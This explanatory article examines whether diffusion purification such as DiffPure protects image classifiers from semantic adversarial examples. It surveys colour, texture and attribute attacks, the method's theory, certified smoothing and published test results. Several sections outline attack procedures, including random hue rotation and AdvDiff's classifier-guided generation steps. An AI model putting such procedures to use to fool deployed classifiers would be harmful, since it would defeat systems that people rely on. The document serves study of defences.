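# Diffusion-model purification against semantic adversarial examples, and how to test it with adaptive attacks

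## Semantic attacks and how diffusion purification works

Diffusion purification defends image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that a person labels correctly but the classifier does not, usually because someone has altered them for that purpose. The defence adds random noise to each incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a type of generative model widely used to make pictures) and passes the result to the classifier. Researchers designed it to remove faint, noise-like alterations. Semantic attacks instead change an image's colours, its textures or some attribute of its subject, and it is much less clear that purification helps against them.

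Suppose two attackers alter a photograph of a red bus to fool a classifier. Each pixel holds three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The first attacker adds a computed pattern too faint for a person to notice, which changes no number by more than 4, a limit usually written 4/255. An ordinary classifier has almost no resistance to this. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a standard suite of such attacks at that limit reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to zero on ImageNet photographs. The second attacker turns the bus blue, which leaves it easily recognizable as a bus. A pixel that held 200, 30, 30 now holds 30, 30, 200, so two of its numbers have changed by 170, more than forty times the first attacker's limit.

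### Three definitions and some examples

The faint pattern is an Lp-bounded attack. An Lp norm measures the size of the difference between two images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack is Lp-bounded if the altered image x′ satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε for a limit ε fixed in advance. The limit is meant to keep the change too small to turn a bus into something else, so nobody has to check by eye that the label is still correct.

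*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) dropped the Lp limit. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image on which the classifier and a human judge disagree. This definition includes every Lp-bounded example. It also includes unmodified photographs that the classifier gets wrong, which is one reason later writers narrowed it.

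Song and colleagues generated handwritten digits from scratch with a generative adversarial network (GAN), searched for ones that a classifier misread, and paid people to say which digit each picture showed. One classifier they attacked had a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could succeed on more than 5.8% of digits. People assigned 88.8% of the pictures that fooled this classifier to the intended digit. This did not violate the guarantee, which covered only small perturbations of existing images.

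A semantic attack changes an image's colour, texture or another attribute so that the classifier errs but a person still sees the true class, as in the blue bus example. The change has no small Lp bound. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) named the idea in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* and defined the task as finding an image x* that people see as the same object as x but the classifier labels differently. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), a later colour attack paper, credits them with the first work in this line.

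Their colour attack is simple and needs only the classifier's answers, not its gradients. They converted each image to a colour system that stores hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation and brightness separately. Then they rotated the hue of every pixel by one random amount and shifted the saturation by another, leaving the brightness alone. If the classifier was still right, they tried again, up to 1,000 times. They allowed larger saturation shifts only gradually, because those make a picture look grey or garish. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of a VGG16 network dropped from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random change of hue was enough for more than 14% of the images. A second network, trained to withstand small perturbations, dropped from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted pictures raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but it only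 prepares a network for the kind of change it was trained on.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) changed the texture of a beacon photograph so that a classifier labelled it a nautilus. They measured texture as correlations between the internal features of a pretrained network, then moved the photograph's correlations towards those of a nautilus picture until the classifier's label changed. Using the texture of a random image left visible artefacts, but using the nautilus picture most similar to the beacon gave results that look like photographs. With a standard setting, the attack produced the target label on 98.0% to 99.7% of images, depending on which of three ImageNet classifiers they attacked.

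The same work includes a colour attack that repaints photographs with a colourization network. Its most striking example, a car on a road turned blue that the classifier labels as a tench (a fish), comes from a version that doesn't constrain the colours. Bhattad and colleagues call that version's output unrealistic. Their preferred version keeps predictable colours, such as the grey of roads, and lets the attack change only less predictable ones, such as those of umbrellas.

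Attribute attacks are the most literal kind of semantic attack. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used a generative model with an adjustable setting for each facial attribute and searched over those settings instead of the pixels. Adding eyeglasses to a woman's face made a gender classifier output "male". Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, edited hair colour and expression so that a face-verification system would match one person to another. Their attack succeeded in 67.7% of attempts on a commercial service that they had never queried while preparing the images.

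Newer attacks mix image editing with image generation. *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides unrestricted attacks into those that modify content (shape, texture or colour) and those that run the image through a generative model, now usually a diffusion model. Some of the latter repeatedly add and remove noise so that no noise pattern survives in the finished image. The purifier does much the same thing, so there is probably little left for it to remove.

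The best human evidence contradicts the common claim in this area that attacked images look natural or that their changes are imperceptible. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated real photographs and photographs altered by three colour attacks and three diffusion-based ones, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03 across the six experiments, while the attacks averaged between −1.69 and −0.52. All six attacks had to beat a classifier trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, which may have required heavier changes than an ordinary classifier would, so the ratings could be somewhat low. *SCOOTER* includes imperceptibility in its definition of an unrestricted example, but for judging a purifier, imperceptibility matters less than whether the image keeps its true label. If a bus looks retouched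 but is still clearly a bus, a defence that lets the classifier call it something else has failed.

### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual destruction of an image by noise. The destruction itself, the forward process, needs no learning. Time t runs from 0, the clean image, to 1, where practically nothing but noise is left. In the version that matters here, each instant shrinks the image slightly and adds a little fresh Gaussian noise:

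dx = −½ β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw

The first term does the shrinking, dw stands for the fresh noise, and β(t) sets the pace, which increases as t grows. An equation of this type, with a random term in it, is a stochastic differential equation. There is a convenient shortcut. Nobody has to simulate all the small steps, because their combined effect up to time t is a single weighted sum of the original image and one draw of standard Gaussian noise z:

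x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · z

Here α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds). It starts at 1 and falls almost to 0, so the image fades as the noise grows.

Reversing the noising is hard because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The score makes it possible. If p_t is the probability density of images after noising to level t, the score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_t(x), which gives a direction in pixel space. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as indicating how to nudge a sample towards more likely regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a model can learn these local gradients without computing how likely an image is. A full density would have to integrate to one over all possible images, which is very awkward to enforce in a neural network. *Maximum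 Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that a score model does not have to meet this requirement.

Each training step picks a clean image and a time t, then makes a noisy copy with the weighted sum above. For that pair of images, the score is exactly −z / √(1 − α(t)), which is the added noise with its sign flipped and rescaled. A neural network receives the noisy copy and t, and training pushes its output towards this value by squared error, so in effect it learns to estimate which part of a noisy image is noise. Because the network isn't given the clean original, the output that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of this value over all the originals that might have produced the noisy copy. That average is the score of p_t.

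With the score in hand, the forward equation has an exact reverse:

dx = −½ β(t) (x + 2 ∇ log p_t(x)) dt + √β(t) dw̄

Time now runs from 1 down to 0, and dw̄ is again fresh noise, so the reverse process is also random. Everything in the equation except the score is known beforehand. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) replaces the score with the trained network's estimate and solves the equation numerically. Starting from pure noise, this produces a new image. The model forms the coarse structure first and the fine detail last, so a run that starts partway, from a moderately noisy image, keeps the layout and regenerates the detail.

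### DiffPure

Nie and colleagues turned that partial run into a defence and called it DiffPure. Given an input x, possibly attacked, it does the following:

1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 and 1 and compute x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · z with a fresh draw of z.
2. Solve the reverse equation from t* down to 0 in steps of 0.001. At each step the network estimates the score, the solver moves the image accordingly, and a little new noise goes in.
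3. Give the resulting image to the classifier, which is exactly the one that was there before.

At t* = 0.1, the second stage takes 100 steps, each requiring a pass through a large network. When Nie and colleagues tried steps ten times smaller, accuracy under attack hardly changed. They used published diffusion models for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the face dataset CelebA-HQ rather than training their own. The ImageNet model receives no class label, so it has only the noisy image to work from.

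The result depends mostly on t*. The procedure returns the attacked image unchanged at t* = 0 and a random image unrelated to the input at t* = 1. In between, the noise has to be strong enough to mask the attacker's pattern but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. Two theorems in the paper formalise this trade-off.

If β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, a common choice, and pixel values run from −1 to 1, then at t* = 0.1 the image is multiplied by about 0.95 and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. That is roughly five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation, which is about 0.06 on this scale.

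The values that Nie and colleagues settled on follow the size of the perturbation and the kind of image:

| Images | Attack and limit | t* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 0.075 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.15 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | L-infinity, 16/255 | 0.4 and 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unattacked images fell steadily as t* increased, for instance from 91.0% at t* = 0.075 to 89.0% at t* = 0.1. Accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. The peak came latest, at t* = 0.15, for an attack that warps the image's geometry instead of adding a pattern to it.

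### Why purification was attractive

The established alternative was adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. This requires more computation than ordinary training, and the protection tends to cover only the kind of attack used in training. A purifier is trained on clean images, without the classifier or any attack, and one can add it to a classifier already in service without retraining either. In principle, its design does not depend on what the attacker will do.

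Purification is older than diffusion models. Defense-GAN (2018) purified images with a GAN, and later methods used energy-based models, which score each image for plausibility, to move the input, with some randomness, towards more plausible images. Nie and colleagues attribute the weak results of these earlier methods to GANs reproducing only part of the variety in their training data, energy-based models producing poor-quality images, and a lack of proper randomness.

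The claim that diffusion purification makes no assumption about the attack is true of the training, but less so of t*, which the defender has to fix before seeing the attack and which worked best at different values for different attacks. In their conclusion, Nie and colleagues also named running time and diffusion models' sensitivity to image colours as limitations. They say the colour sensitivity makes their method "incapable of defending color-related corruptions", but they did not test this with a colour attack in the paper.

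### The vocabulary of testing

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked images that the purifier and classifier together label correctly. Robust accuracy is the same percentage for attacked images. It means little without a description of the attack, because it only measures performance against the attacks that were tried. Sample size also matters. Attacking through a purifier is so slow that Nie and colleagues mostly measured robust accuracy on 512 images, though they used the full test sets for clean accuracy.

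In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the error. The term doesn't specify which model, and this causes confusion when a purifier is used with a classifier. In a transferred attack, the attacker has full access to the classifier, crafts an image against it alone, and then submits that image to the purifier and classifier together. This tests whether the purifier disrupts an alteration that was made without taking it into account. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, which for a purifier means optimizing the image through the noising and denoising as well. Robust accuracy can differ widely between the two attacks. In DiffPure's original evaluation on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, it was 89.6% against transferred attacks and 70.6% against adaptive ones.

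Adaptive attacks on a purifier are difficult because the defence gives a different output on every run and its gradient has to pass back through a hundred or more network evaluations. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles the randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs of the defence, 20 in most of Nie and colleagues' tests. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but, when computing gradients, replaces a step that is hard to differentiate with a simple approximation, often by assuming the step changed nothing. Gradient obfuscation occurs when a defence's gradients are missing, wrong or too noisy to guide an attack although adversarial examples still exist, so the defence looks stronger than it is.

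## What theory says about which changes survive purification

Adding noise to an image and then removing it is a mathematical operation, so theory can partly predict which changes survive. The two theorems Nie and colleagues proved about DiffPure are the usual justification for the method, but they guarantee very little against a large change. A simpler calculation in their paper's appendix is more informative.

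### DiffPure's two theorems

The convergence theorem compares clean and attacked images as the noise grows. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to level t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p_t ‖ q_t) is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, and it measures how easily one could tell the distributions apart. By the theorem, it never rises:

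∂D(p_t ‖ q_t) / ∂t ≤ 0

Equality holds only when the two distributions are already identical. The proof assumes smooth densities that fall off quickly, and shows that the rate of change is −½ β(t) times the average squared difference between the two scores, so the rate cannot be positive. For any tolerance, there is therefore some t* at which the two distributions differ by less than that tolerance. Starting from t*, the reverse process produces much the same distribution of images for attacked inputs as for clean ones.

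The proof doesn't require q to be a distribution of attacked images. The inequality would also hold if p were photographs of dogs and q photographs of cats, because enough noise makes all images look alike. The theorem doesn't say how much of the difference remains at a usable noise level, which is what a defender needs to know. It also applies to distributions, not individual images, so a purifier's outputs could match the distribution of clean photographs perfectly while many of them showed the wrong animal.

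The distance bound concerns a single image. Let x be the clean image, ε_a the attacker's perturbation and x̂ the purified result. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

where γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*. For an image with d pixel values, C_δ = √(2d + 4√(d ln(1/δ)) + 4 ln(1/δ)). The constant C_s comes from an assumption that the network's score never exceeds C_s/2 in size.

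Both terms after ‖ε_a‖ grow with t*, so the bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing and the whole perturbation remains. Nie and colleagues use the bound to argue that t* must not be too large, but it cannot show that purification removes any of the perturbation, because it includes the full ‖ε_a‖ at every noise level.

The bound is loose even for small attacks. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, the middle term is about 27.5 at t* = 0.1 and 95% probability, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. An 8/255 perturbation at full strength in every value has an L2 size of about 3.5. Under the bound, the purified image could therefore be roughly nine times as far from the clean one as the attacked image was, before counting the last term. If the blue bus from the earlier example filled a quarter of such a picture, its recolouring would have an L2 size of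 about 30.

Later papers on purification raise similar objections. *ADBM* (2024) trains a diffusion model specifically to turn noised adversarial images back into clean ones, and proves that this would remove adversarial noise completely if the training loss fell to zero. It also states that no equally strong guarantee can be derived for DiffPure. *LoRID* (2024) points out that earlier theory of score-based purification assumes the network has learned the score perfectly. That assumption is especially doubtful when an attacker is steering the network towards bad estimates.

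### A case with an exact answer

Nie and colleagues checked their gradient code on an example in which the data follow a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution. This example can be solved exactly, so it also gives a formula for the fraction of a perturbation that survives purification, although they did not use it for that purpose.

Think of a direction in pixel space as a pattern that one can add to a picture, such as a fine checkerboard or a slight reddening of every pixel, scaled to an L2 size of 1. Suppose that clean images vary along this direction with mean μ and variance s, and that an attacker pushes an image x along it by a distance h. After noising to level t* and an exact reverse run, the average output is

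[(1 − α) μ + s α (x + h)] / (1 − α + s α)

with α short for α(t*). This is a weighted average of what clean images usually look like and what the input shows. The purified image keeps, on average, this fraction of the attacker's push:

k = s α / (1 − α + s α)

With the usual schedule, in which β rises from 0.1 to 20, α is 0.896 at t* = 0.1. The formula then gives these surviving fractions:

| Variance s of clean images | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.15 | t* = 0.4 |
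|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 27% | 2% |
| 1 | 90% | 79% | 20% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 96% |

k does not depend on h, the size of the push. In this model, a large change is therefore no harder to remove than a small one, and removal depends only on how much clean images vary in the same way. If they vary little, the purifier treats the change as noise and pulls the image back towards the average. If they vary a lot, it leaves the change alone because the attacked value is plausible for a clean image.

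The output is also random. For a given input, the noise added at the start and the noise in the reverse run give the output a variance of s(1 − k²). For s = 0.01 and t* = 0.1 this is 0.0099, almost the full variance of clean images along that direction, so the purifier replaces nearly all of the input's detail there with a new random sample instead of recovering the original. Response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggest something similar for real purifiers, which rarely reverse a perturbation and more often weaken it by smoothing.

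The same fraction k applies to the KL divergence in the convergence theorem. If the attacker shifts every image by h along this direction, the divergence between the clean and attacked distributions starts at h²/(2s), and noising to t* multiplies it by exactly k. For s = 1 and t* = 0.1, the divergence falls, as the theorem requires, but 90% of it remains when the reverse run begins.

### From one direction to a whole photograph

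An image has thousands of directions, and for Gaussian data the rule applies to each principal direction separately. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) gives the surviving fraction as λ / (λ + σ²), where λ is the variance of the data along a principal direction and σ² is the variance of the noise relative to the image, equal to (1 − α)/α. This is the formula for k in different symbols. At t* = 0.1, σ is about 0.34. Changes along directions with variance far above σ² survive, and changes along directions with variance far below it disappear.

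In natural images these variances fall off steeply, as a power law. Wang and Pehlevan note that for faces the directions with the most variance describe coarse changes in shape, while those with the least describe fine texture. The overall colour of a scene varies greatly between photographs, but the amount of any particular pattern of pixel-sized speckles hardly varies.

The variance along a broad direction can be far above 1, because it adds up over every pixel. Suppose the average brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures varied with a standard deviation of 0.18, on the scale from −1 to 1. The variance along the direction "all 3,072 values rise together" would then be 3,072 × 0.18², or about 100, as in the bottom row of the table, where even t* = 0.4 removes only 4% of a shift. At t* = 0.1, noise of 0.32 per value averages out to about 0.006 over the whole picture, far too little to hide a change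 in overall brightness.

Real images are not Gaussian, so this analysis depends on how well a Gaussian approximates them. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2024) compared the scores of three networks, trained on CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces, with the score of a Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance as the training images. The Gaussian accounted for more than 99% of the learned score above a noise level of σ = 1.08, but the match was worse at lower noise. On DiffPure's schedule, that threshold corresponds to a t* of about 0.27. The settings for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are 0.075 to 0.15, so those runs stay entirely within the less accurate range. A run that starts at 0.4 also passes through that range as it denoises.

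The percentages for small t* are therefore rough. The prediction about broad colour looks safer, because when Wang and Vastola started the Gaussian formula and the trained networks from the same noise, the resulting pictures agreed closely in overall palette, background and layout, and differed more in detail.

At lower noise the learned score looks more like that of a mixture of several Gaussians, each covering one cluster of images, so an image is believable if it lies near any one of them. Red and blue buses might form two clusters, with few buses of intermediate colours, and a bus that an attacker has moved all the way to the blue cluster would then stay there. A blue road has no cluster nearby, so a good network might well pull it back towards grey. The colour attack that Bhattad and colleagues preferred repaints umbrellas and leaves roads grey, so its changes are the kind that purification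 would leave in place.

Purification may affect some semantic attacks more than others. Wang and Vastola cite evidence that skin colour, head orientation and gender vary more across face images than glasses or hair texture. If so, a purifier should be more likely to disturb the eyeglasses in Joshi and colleagues' attack than to disturb a change in skin tone. By the same reasoning, purification should weaken attacks that use fine texture more than those that use broad colour.

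### Why more noise is not a remedy

A purifier that works as intended preserves plausible colours and attributes, so it also preserves an attack that changes only those. If an attacker turns a red bus blue, the purifier should return a blue bus, and the classifier then receives the colour that the attacker chose. Blue buses exist, and nothing in the image shows that this one used to be red.

The defender can raise t* until the noise hides the colour, but noise also hides the class. *Critical windows* (2024) describes a window of noise levels for each feature of an image. An image keeps the feature if it is noised to a level below the window and then denoised, and loses it if the level is above the window. More noise would therefore defeat a semantic attack if the window for the altered attribute lay below the window for the class, but for broad colour it may well lie above.

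The evidence comes from experiments that add noise to a clean image, denoise it and compare the result with the original, which is DiffPure's procedure without an attack. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) did this on a large scale with ImageNet images. At intermediate noise levels the class changed suddenly, but some low-level features of the original remained. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) puts this change at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 of the full noising time. If that experiment's schedule matched DiffPure's, α at t = 0.65 would be about 0.014, and the Gaussian formula would still pass 59% of a shift along a direction with s = 100. A purifier run at that noise level could change the object in the image and still keep the attacker's colour changes.

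*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the average squared pixel error rises smoothly as the noise grows, even where the class flips abruptly, so pixel distance doesn't show where the flip occurs. This is one more reason not to read much into DiffPure's distance bound, since the label can change even when the distance is modest.

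Classifiers lose accuracy at much lower noise than that. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) purified unattacked ImageNet photographs at t* = 0.15. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.6% for a ResNet-50, and by 5.6% and 6.8% for two transformer-based classifiers, ViT-B and Swin-B. *NADD* (2026) illustrates the problem using a toy distribution with two peaks, at 1 and −1. If enough noise is added, denoising can move a sample from one peak to the other.

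Some researchers have tried to escape the trade-off by varying the noise across the image. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call removing perturbations and keeping the meaning contradictory aims when one noise level has to serve both. Their method adds strong noise to the regions that the classifier attends to most and weak noise elsewhere. This makes sense for a faint pattern spread over the picture. But if the attack recolours a bus, the strong noise would presumably land on the bus, which is also where the evidence for the class is.

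### Where small perturbations lie in the spectrum

The Gaussian calculation suggests that purification works against Lp-bounded attacks because those attacks mostly change images in directions where clean images vary little. One can check this with a Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies for edges and fine texture. A uniform tint has a frequency of zero.

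Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, compared the spectra of clean and attacked images. The spectra matched at low and middle frequencies and diverged at high ones, though the exact distribution differed between attacks. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, separated each spectrum into amplitude (how strong each wave is) and phase (where its crests fall), and found that adversarial perturbations damaged both more as frequency increased. They also proved that DiffPure's forward step disrupts every frequency, more so as t* grows, so ordinary purification damages broad structure that the attack had barely changed.

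Both groups built purifiers that protect the low frequencies. FreqPure, the method of Pei and Ma's group, repeats the following at each reverse step:

1. Estimate the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. Replace the low-frequency amplitudes of that estimate with those of the attacked input.
3. Force its low-frequency phases to stay within a set distance of the input's phases, and leave the high frequencies to the diffusion model.

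MANI-Pure also changes the forward step, adding more noise to frequency bands where the image has little energy. On CIFAR-10, combining the two raised clean accuracy from 86.5% to 94.1%.

Preserving the input's low-frequency amplitudes is a mistake against a colour attack. The zero-frequency amplitude of each colour channel is its average value, so FreqPure copies the attacked image's overall tint into the result at every step. Huang and colleagues tested FreqPure on L-infinity and L2 attacks, where the input's low frequencies are mostly trustworthy. Some white-box attacks deliberately change the low frequencies, so FreqPure can't rely on them in those cases.

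Lp-style perturbations do not all lie in fine detail either. Amerehi and Healy attacked three ImageNet classifiers while penalising the L2 size of the change. The perturbations for ResNet-50 were mainly at high frequencies, but those for ViT-B and Swin-B were mainly at middle to low frequencies. A frequency profile measured on one type of network may therefore not apply to another.

Purification still helped in those tests, and it helped the transformer-based classifiers more than ResNet-50, which is somewhat hard to explain by frequency alone. But the perturbations were small and the attacks were transferred, so weakening a perturbation slightly, or changing the detail around it, may be enough to make it fail. The Gaussian formula predicts how much of a change survives, but it doesn't predict whether the remainder still fools the classifier.

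### Certified robustness by denoising

Stronger guarantees do exist for a close relative of DiffPure. They rest on randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a vote. The system makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each and returns the most common label. If the winning label has a probability p above one half, a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees that no perturbation with an L2 size below

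R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a shift much smaller than σ leaves the clouds of noisy copies around the two images largely overlapping, so the votes cannot differ by much. The guarantee holds against every attack of that size, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which would make p small. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues therefore placed a ready-made diffusion model in front of the classifier in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They found the time step whose noise matches σ, denoised each noisy copy with a single pass through the network, classified the result and counted the votes. The single pass gave blurry images, but the full step-by-step process tended to invent sharp details that changed what the picture showed. They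 used 10,000 noisy copies to certify an ImageNet photograph.

The share of ImageNet photographs that the system both classified correctly and certified falls quickly with the radius:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% |

These radii are for images of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so each image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Brightening every value by 8/255, which is barely visible, makes a change with an L2 size of √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. This is four times the largest radius in the table. A radius of 0.5 covers a uniform shift of only a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and a radius of 3 covers about two steps. Turning a bus that fills a quarter of the frame from red to blue has an L2 size of about 106.

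Part of this gap is unrelated to colour and arises because L2 certificates on large images cover only small perturbations. Any perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has the same L2 size of 12.2, including the faint patterns of an L-infinity attack. A better certificate might one day reach the fixed limit of an L-infinity attack, but a semantic attack has no small limit.

Adding more noise would not let the defender certify robustness to the uniform 8/255 shift either. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.2σ, even if every copy receives the right label. Covering the shift would take a σ of about 3.8, nearly four times the range from black to white. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, accuracy on unattacked images had already dropped from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 60.0% at σ = 1. They suspect that on very noisy inputs the diffusion model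 starts to fill in content from other classes.

Outside the certified radius, the theorem neither guarantees robustness nor implies that an attack will succeed. A colour shift of size 12 or 106 might not fool the system, but only an actual attack can show whether it does.

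## Tests with colour changes and generated images not aimed at the purifier

Nie and colleagues conceded that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. A possible reason, based on the Gaussian calculation, is that purification does not remove broad colour changes because clean photographs also vary this way. Several groups have since tested diffusion purifiers on recoloured, edited and generated images. None tailored the images to the purifier, so the results measure how well it defends against an attacker who ignores it.

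### Recoloured photographs

Chen and Lu (2025) tested colour changes directly in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*. They built a dataset called ColoredImageNet by giving ImageNet photographs the colours of other photographs. Their colour transfer method, from Reinhard and colleagues (2001), shifts and stretches an image's colour values until their average and spread match those of a target image. They used 20 targets, so each photograph appears in 20 colour schemes with its original shapes and label.

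They compared their own purifier, MAEP, which uses no diffusion, with three diffusion purifiers: DiffPure, ScoreOpt (which adjusts the input until the score network rates it as more likely) and MimicDiffusion (which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide). MAEP is a network trained to turn attacked images into their clean versions and to fill in hidden patches of the image. From ordinary ImageNet photographs to ColoredImageNet, accuracy fell about twice as much with the diffusion purifiers as with MAEP.

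The colours in ColoredImageNet were not chosen to fool the classifier, so a real colour attack should reduce accuracy more. Some of the accuracy loss would occur without any purifier, because odd colours make photographs harder to classify. MAEP changes images very little, so its loss, which is about half that of the diffusion purifiers, is a rough estimate of that part. The rest of the diffusion purifiers' loss probably comes from purification itself.

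Chen and Lu say this is because classifiers usually train on photographs with randomly altered colours, while diffusion models don't, since they would then generate unnatural pictures. A strangely coloured photograph therefore resembles the classifier's training images but not the purifier's, and the purifier moves it towards its own. This doesn't fit well with the Gaussian calculation, in which an overall tint barely changes at the usual noise levels. Damage to detail may be a better explanation. The image-quality scores that Chen and Lu report imply that, even on ordinary photographs, DiffPure typically changed each pixel value by 14 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 5 for MAEP. Regenerated detail may well be worse when the colours around it are unlike those in the purifier's training images.

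Another of their experiments also counts against the idea that purification pulls unfamiliar images towards the training data. They purified CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 different classes. Clean accuracy rose from 89.6% with the matching model to 94.5%, close to the classifier's 94.8% without purification, while robust accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The reverse swap had the same effect. The mismatched purifier seems to have changed the images less and left more of the attack in place.

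MAEP handles colour better than DiffPure, but that doesn't make it the better defence. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it reached 73.9% robust accuracy compared with DiffPure's 67.1%, but this was tested only with transferred attacks. MAEP is a single network pass, so gradients through it are easy to compute, but Chen and Lu did not try an attack that uses them. A purifier can also preserve too much of its input. Chen and Lu tested DDA, a diffusion method for repairing corrupted photographs that uses the input's low frequencies as a guide. It kept 77.9% clean accuracy, but only 1.4% robust accuracy against the same transferred attacks.

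### Generated pictures and edited photographs

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers on images from two attacks that search for the classifier's mistakes. One attack generates images from scratch and the other edits photographs.

The generator is AdvDiff, which Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, designed around a diffusion model that can draw a requested class. To make a picture of a mushroom that a classifier mislabels, it works as follows:

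1. Start from pure noise and take an ordinary denoising step towards a mushroom.
2. Move the result slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in a chosen wrong label.
3. Repeat both steps until the picture is finished.
4. Adjust the starting noise according to the classifier's response to the finished picture, and run the process again if more rounds remain. Keep a picture if the classifier gives it the wrong label.

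The second step is

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_{t−1})

where y_a is the wrong label, p_f the classifier's probability for it, s a strength setting and σ_t² the variance of the noise at that step. In the basic version of the method this variance shrinks as the picture becomes cleaner. The classifier therefore has most influence early on, while the layout and shapes are forming, and those are what a purifier running at a low noise level preserves.

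The other attack, DiffAttack, converts a real photograph into a latent, the compressed form in which some diffusion models process images, and optimizes that latent until the decoded image fools the classifier. It is called the "latent attack" below because Kang and colleagues' unrelated attack on purifiers themselves is also named DiffAttack.

Each cell in this table gives the accuracy in per cent, first without an attack and then with one. The classifiers were a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

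| Purifier | AdvDiff, CIFAR-10 | AdvDiff, ImageNet | Latent attack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 95.42 → 21.56 | 91.48 → 24.82 | 68.22 → 59.15 |
| MimicDiffusion | 96.21 → 23.23 | 92.54 → 25.35 | 66.92 → 60.17 |
| Dai and colleagues' defence | 96.80 → 33.97 | 97.83 → 42.21 | 75.28 → 65.51 |
| Same, fine-tuned | 96.92 → 37.66 | 97.55 → 43.09 | 74.89 → 66.37 |

DiffPure's accuracy fell by 74 and 67 percentage points under AdvDiff but by only 9 under the latent attack. Two other diffusion purifiers did about as badly against AdvDiff, with accuracies of 24.9% to 26.7%. Accuracy before the attacks differs because the unattacked images for AdvDiff came from the same generator without the adversarial step, and classifiers label those more accurately than real photographs.

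The gap between the two attacks probably comes from their starting points. The latent attack edits a photograph that the classifier usually gets right, and most of the evidence for the true class survives the edit. Dai and colleagues therefore describe it as closer to a perturbation. AdvDiff has no correctly classified original for purification to restore. Dai, Liang and Xiao aim to generate pictures that belong to the requested class but are misclassified. If the attack works as intended, these pictures are already plausible images, so there is nothing in them for a purifier to correct.

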